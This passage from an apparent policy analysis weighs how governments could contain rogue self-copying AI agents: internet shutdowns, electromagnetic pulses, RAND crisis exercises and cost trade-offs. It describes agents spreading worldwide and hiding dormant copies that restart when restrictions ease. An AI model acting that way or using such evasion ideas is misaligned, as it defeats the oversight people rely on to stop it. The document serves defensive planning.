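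A cautious government could use similar tools defensively. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses before a worm arrives. That would leave existing agents with fewer systems to spread to, but it would not remove them.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would try to stop rogue agents from copying themselves and co-ordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

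The first uses the system through which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew this information at once, nearly all of the internet would become unreachable. Most of these networks probably belong to companies outside the United States, so the US government would need their co-operation or a way to compel it. Automatic safeguards might also reverse the change.

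The second uses the domain name system, which translates memorable names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of this system. Nine have headquarters in US territory and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this one would be easier to arrange. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. More seriously, an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names.

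The third is to disconnect the equipment. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Some traffic would continue, because large companies have private links and some connections run through satellites or stay within one country.

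The effect of a partial shutdown on the agents would depend on what they had to send. Copying a one-terabyte model over a link carrying a million bits per second would take about three months, whereas copying the 50 kilobytes of text that define a lighter agent would take less than half a second. But the shutdown might cut the lighter agent off from every model that could answer its requests. Agents that already had a model on their own machine would keep running there.

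Vermeer says that a shutdown could contain the AI but not eradicate it, and that people would have to organise the eradication without using the internet. This is a serious drawback because a shutdown would take away most of the methods that have worked against botnets. The operations against Emotet and Sality both relied on the internet. A hunter/killer AI would also need a connection to travel.

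Shutting down the internet would also hurt people directly. Payments, traffic control, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies depend on it to some extent. Gruetzemacher warns that even an outage of several days could badly disrupt the supply chains that deliver food and medicine.

### Electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to wreck the computers and power supplies the AI depends on. The explosions would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics.

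Judging by Vermeer's figures, this would probably be a poor weapon against an AI. A single explosion would produce at least three-quarters of the maximum field strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere would need time to recover between them.

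Buildings would protect much of the equipment inside them from the electromagnetic pulse. Its field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, and a windowless building with metal walls would reduce that tenfold. Large data centres are often built somewhat like that, while the power grid has long exposed lines that collect the pulse's energy. The attack might therefore leave many of the AI's processors intact while cutting off electricity to hospitals. Loss of power would eventually stop the data centres too, but a government could get that result with much less damage by switching off their supply.

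Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option, and that seems right. A pulse would make sense only against an AI that threatened human survival, and only if it harmed the AI more than the people fighting it.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world. This supports the structural side less than it may appear to, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that needed long negotiation with other countries. A well-organised campaign would presumably use these measures first. The paper recommends planning them in advance because the unilateral options look so bad.

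### What officials asked for in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises on a similar crisis, which RAND began running in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

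In the first half, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water, power and vehicles across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents with no human in control, which had spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

The exercises did not end with votes, so the results are a record of what participants discussed and what they wished they had. In the first half, participants most wanted to know who was behind the attack. Some wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and better defending critical infrastructure.

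Once they knew about the rogue agents, participants in all four exercises wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups thought co-operation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and wanted a private channel to Beijing that was in place before the crisis. Smith and colleagues report that many participants said it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively.

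That pessimism should not count for much as a forecast, because the scenario told participants that early containment had failed and the agents had already spread everywhere. The exercises are better evidence about how high a priority removal would be. With 26 people dead and factories under the agents' control, nobody needed persuading that this was an emergency, and people with government experience were willing to discuss nuclear-scale responses. But they lacked a list of things to switch off, the legal and technical means to do it, and some idea of what would happen next.

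Participants expected their emergency measures to significantly affect society and the economy. This worried them a good deal, and they asked for estimates of the effects, but nobody could provide any. They also questioned whether the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines, and wanted ways to switch off only the riskiest ones.

These RAND publications and Gruetzemacher's paper come from a small group of connected researchers. Vermeer co-wrote the report on the exercises, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication. Their agreement that current tools are inadequate is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among three separate groups would be.

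### Whether side effects are a limit of their own

Giving removal a higher priority includes tolerating more side effects, so a sufficiently frightened government might accept more damage to remove a rogue AI. Beyond some point, accepting more would be irrational. Gruetzemacher proposes that defenders use a class of measures only when the harm from the AI is at least comparable to the harm from the measures.

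Amodei's figures show how restrictive this is. Suppose a swarm would do $300 billion of damage, and stopping it would require a two-week global internet shutdown costing $100 billion a day. The shutdown would cost $1.4 trillion, so even if it was certain to work, it would be worthwhile only if people expected much worse damage to follow.

Cheaper measures also weaken the case for drastic ones. If closing accounts and controlling processors reduced the expected damage from $300 billion to $30 billion, removing the remaining agents would be worth at most $30 billion. A sensible government would then probably stop at containment, however seriously it took the threat at first. The exception is if the remaining agents could improve or multiply again, because the government would also have to count the damage they might do later, and estimate it before any of it had happened.

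#### Not knowing when to stop

Drastic measures also cost more the longer they last, and defenders might not know when it was safe to end them. Gruetzemacher distinguishes stopping an AI from operating freely, which defenders can do by taking away its infrastructure, from "neutralising" it, which is close to what eradication means here. If defenders restore the infrastructure before neutralising the AI, it can operate roughly as freely as before. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when restrictions ease. Even without such a program, copies on machines that had lost power or a connection might resume when these came back.

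Suppose one copy is left and searchers have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each day. They would need 22 days to reduce the chance of missing it to 10 per cent, and 44 days to reduce it to 1 per cent. At $100 billion a day, the extra 22 days would cost $2.2 trillion. If the copy was dormant and the daily chance of finding it was close to zero, no realistic amount of time would be enough.

Gruetzemacher knows of one surefire solution: leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing equipment before reconnecting would also almost certainly work. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the AI had already brought humanity close to an existential disaster.

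Gruetzemacher expects "swarms" of fairly simple agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices to be difficult to eradicate, because they are everywhere and keep adapting, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Of the possible rogue populations, these swarms most resemble botnets and are the least likely to justify an internet shutdown. Only very capable agents would justify one, and for now those agents need hardware that governments can find.

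#### Damage that more determination would not reduce

Some side effects would be a problem even for a government willing to accept any damage. Cutting off the internet or the power supply would also stop the people trying to remove the AI from working, so beyond some point harsher measures make success less likely. A government also cannot accept the damage on behalf of other countries, and a nuclear-armed state might respond to an electromagnetic pulse with missiles.

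Collateral damage therefore inherently limits the most extreme measures, but for the others it depends partly on how well defenders prepare. Gruetzemacher recommends installing automatic "circuit-breakers" in advance, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. These could quickly disconnect a facility or part of a network and let people restore it after checking it. They would work better against accidents than against a determined opponent, since an AI that resisted would still be there after the reset.

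Societies could also prepare for an internet shutdown by stockpiling food and medical supplies and installing backup power. A week without the internet would then do less harm, so a government could order a shutdown against a smaller threat and might act earlier, while there were fewer copies to find. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe of this kind, but according to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on their findings.
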